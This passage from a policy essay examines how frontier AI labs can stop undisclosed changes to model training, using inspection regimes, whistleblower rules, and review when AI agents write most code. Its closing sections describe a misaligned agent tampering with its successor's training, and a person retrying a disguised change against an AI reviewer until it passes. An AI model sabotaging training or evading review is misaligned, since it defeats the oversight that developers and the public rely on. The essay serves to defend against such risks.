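| Source of authority | Law | The company's agreement | The company's agreement |
| Control over what they publish | The agency decides | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
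| Power to stop a release | Regulators can refuse approval, block imports or suspend a business | None announced | None announced |

It is much harder for staff to mislead resident evaluators than visiting inspectors, because they would have to stage their ordinary work every day. Kaketsuken's staff rehearsed their answers before inspectors arrived. If the job included it, a resident evaluator with access to the logs could compare a training run with its approved plan, though six people could check only a sample of runs.

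Outside reviewers' independence depends more on the company's goodwill than an inspector's does. An inspector can come back whether or not the manufacturer liked the last report, whereas an AI company could decline to renew a reviewer's agreement. Anthropic sensibly bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research, published both its original review and an updated one that took account of planned corrections, and recommended that readers use the original. This is also mildly encouraging, because a reviewer trying to please the company would more likely have published only the update.

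Neither company has announced that outsiders can stop a release. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. Evaluators therefore have to rely on publicity, which is weaker and usually slower than a Qualified Person's refusal to certify a drug batch. An evaluator who found an unexplained file in a release run on a Friday could object to a release planned for Monday but could not prevent it.

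### Protection for people who report a change

Insiders exposed the false records at both Kaketsuken and Able, so how whistleblowers are treated matters as much as inspectors' powers. According to Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, the law protects people who report violations of its requirements or specific and substantial dangers that catastrophic risk poses to public health and safety.

An employee who notices a colleague's odd dataset may not need this whistleblower protection, since they can tell their manager. It matters more if the manager ordered the change or tells them to forget it. The employee would then have to show that the change broke the law or created a serious danger, and a vague company framework makes a violation harder to show. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about following its own framework, partly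 so that existing whistleblower protections would apply. This would help an employee who knew that the company had claimed two approvals for a run but obtained only one.

Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously to either the Responsible Scaling Officer or at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The company promises to investigate and to protect staff from retaliation. If the report is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The policy has no such rule for reports about the CEO, though the board receives quarterly updates on all reports and prompt notice of any that the company substantiates and that involve a material safety risk. A direct route to the board would be better for reporting an undisclosed change ordered by the company's leadership.

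### When AI writes the change

All of these rules assume that one person makes a change and another checks it. That assumption is out of date at Anthropic, where the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. By September 2026, Claude's share of code contributions was over 90 percent, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Each engineer was also contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

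This can let one person satisfy a two-person rule without anyone deciding to relax it. Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent to change the program that filters training data. The agent submits the change under its own account, and the researcher approves it as the reviewer. The record shows an author and a reviewer, as the rule requires, but only one person was involved.

The company should therefore treat the person who instructed an agent as the author of the agent's change, and require approval from someone else. If one agent passes work to another, the record has to identify the person who started the chain. Some agents may work for days on a broad goal, such as making training more stable, and choose their own changes. The person who set the goal should answer for all of those changes, and a second person should approve any that affect a release run.

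The volume of code is a harder problem. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much code with the same care would take 45 hours a day. An engineer who still had only an hour could read about 2 percent of it. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* describes one engineer who supervised more than 800 fixes by Claude for a single class of errors. Reviewing each fix for five minutes would have taken about 67 hours. Because fixes like these are mostly harmless, a reviewer would be tempted to approve them in bulk and could approve an undisclosed change along with them.

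AI reviewers can read every change. TokenFeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code* reports an estimate that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the issues that human reviewers had missed. That is a substantial gain, but those issues were presumably accidents. A researcher who disguises a change can try different versions on the same AI reviewer until one passes, so the company should log and limit these attempts. It should also review code with a different model from the one that wrote it, since two copies of a model are likely to overlook the same things.

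People should keep reviewing the most important changes. Most of the code an AI company writes doesn't affect what its models learn. If software can identify the small share that affects training data, rewards, release settings or the review system itself, a second person could read those changes carefully and leave the rest to AI. The sorting software would then need the strictest protection, because someone who altered it could keep any other change from reaching a human reviewer.

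An AI agent might also make an undisclosed change that nobody requested. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from its developer's, could tamper with the training of its successor. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model in a government agency can pose the same risks as a disloyal employee, and that insider-risk programmes have yet to adapt. Requiring approval and keeping logs would work against an agent much as they do against a person, as long as the agent cannot approve changes or edit the logs. Nobody knows whether the prospect of being shut down or retrained would deter an agent in the way that the prospect of dismissal deters a researcher.

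AI-written changes do have one advantage for investigators. A researcher who uses an agent has to tell it what to do, which creates a record that editing by hand would not. The company can keep those instructions with the change and have a reviewer compare them with the reason on the approval form. Someone who asked for a dataset that favours a particular company, and then described it as better product advice, would have left written evidence of the real purpose. To avoid this, the researcher would have to write the change by hand or use an AI tool outside the company's systems. In a team where agents write nearly all the code, a large handwritten change to a release run would itself be reason for a closer review.
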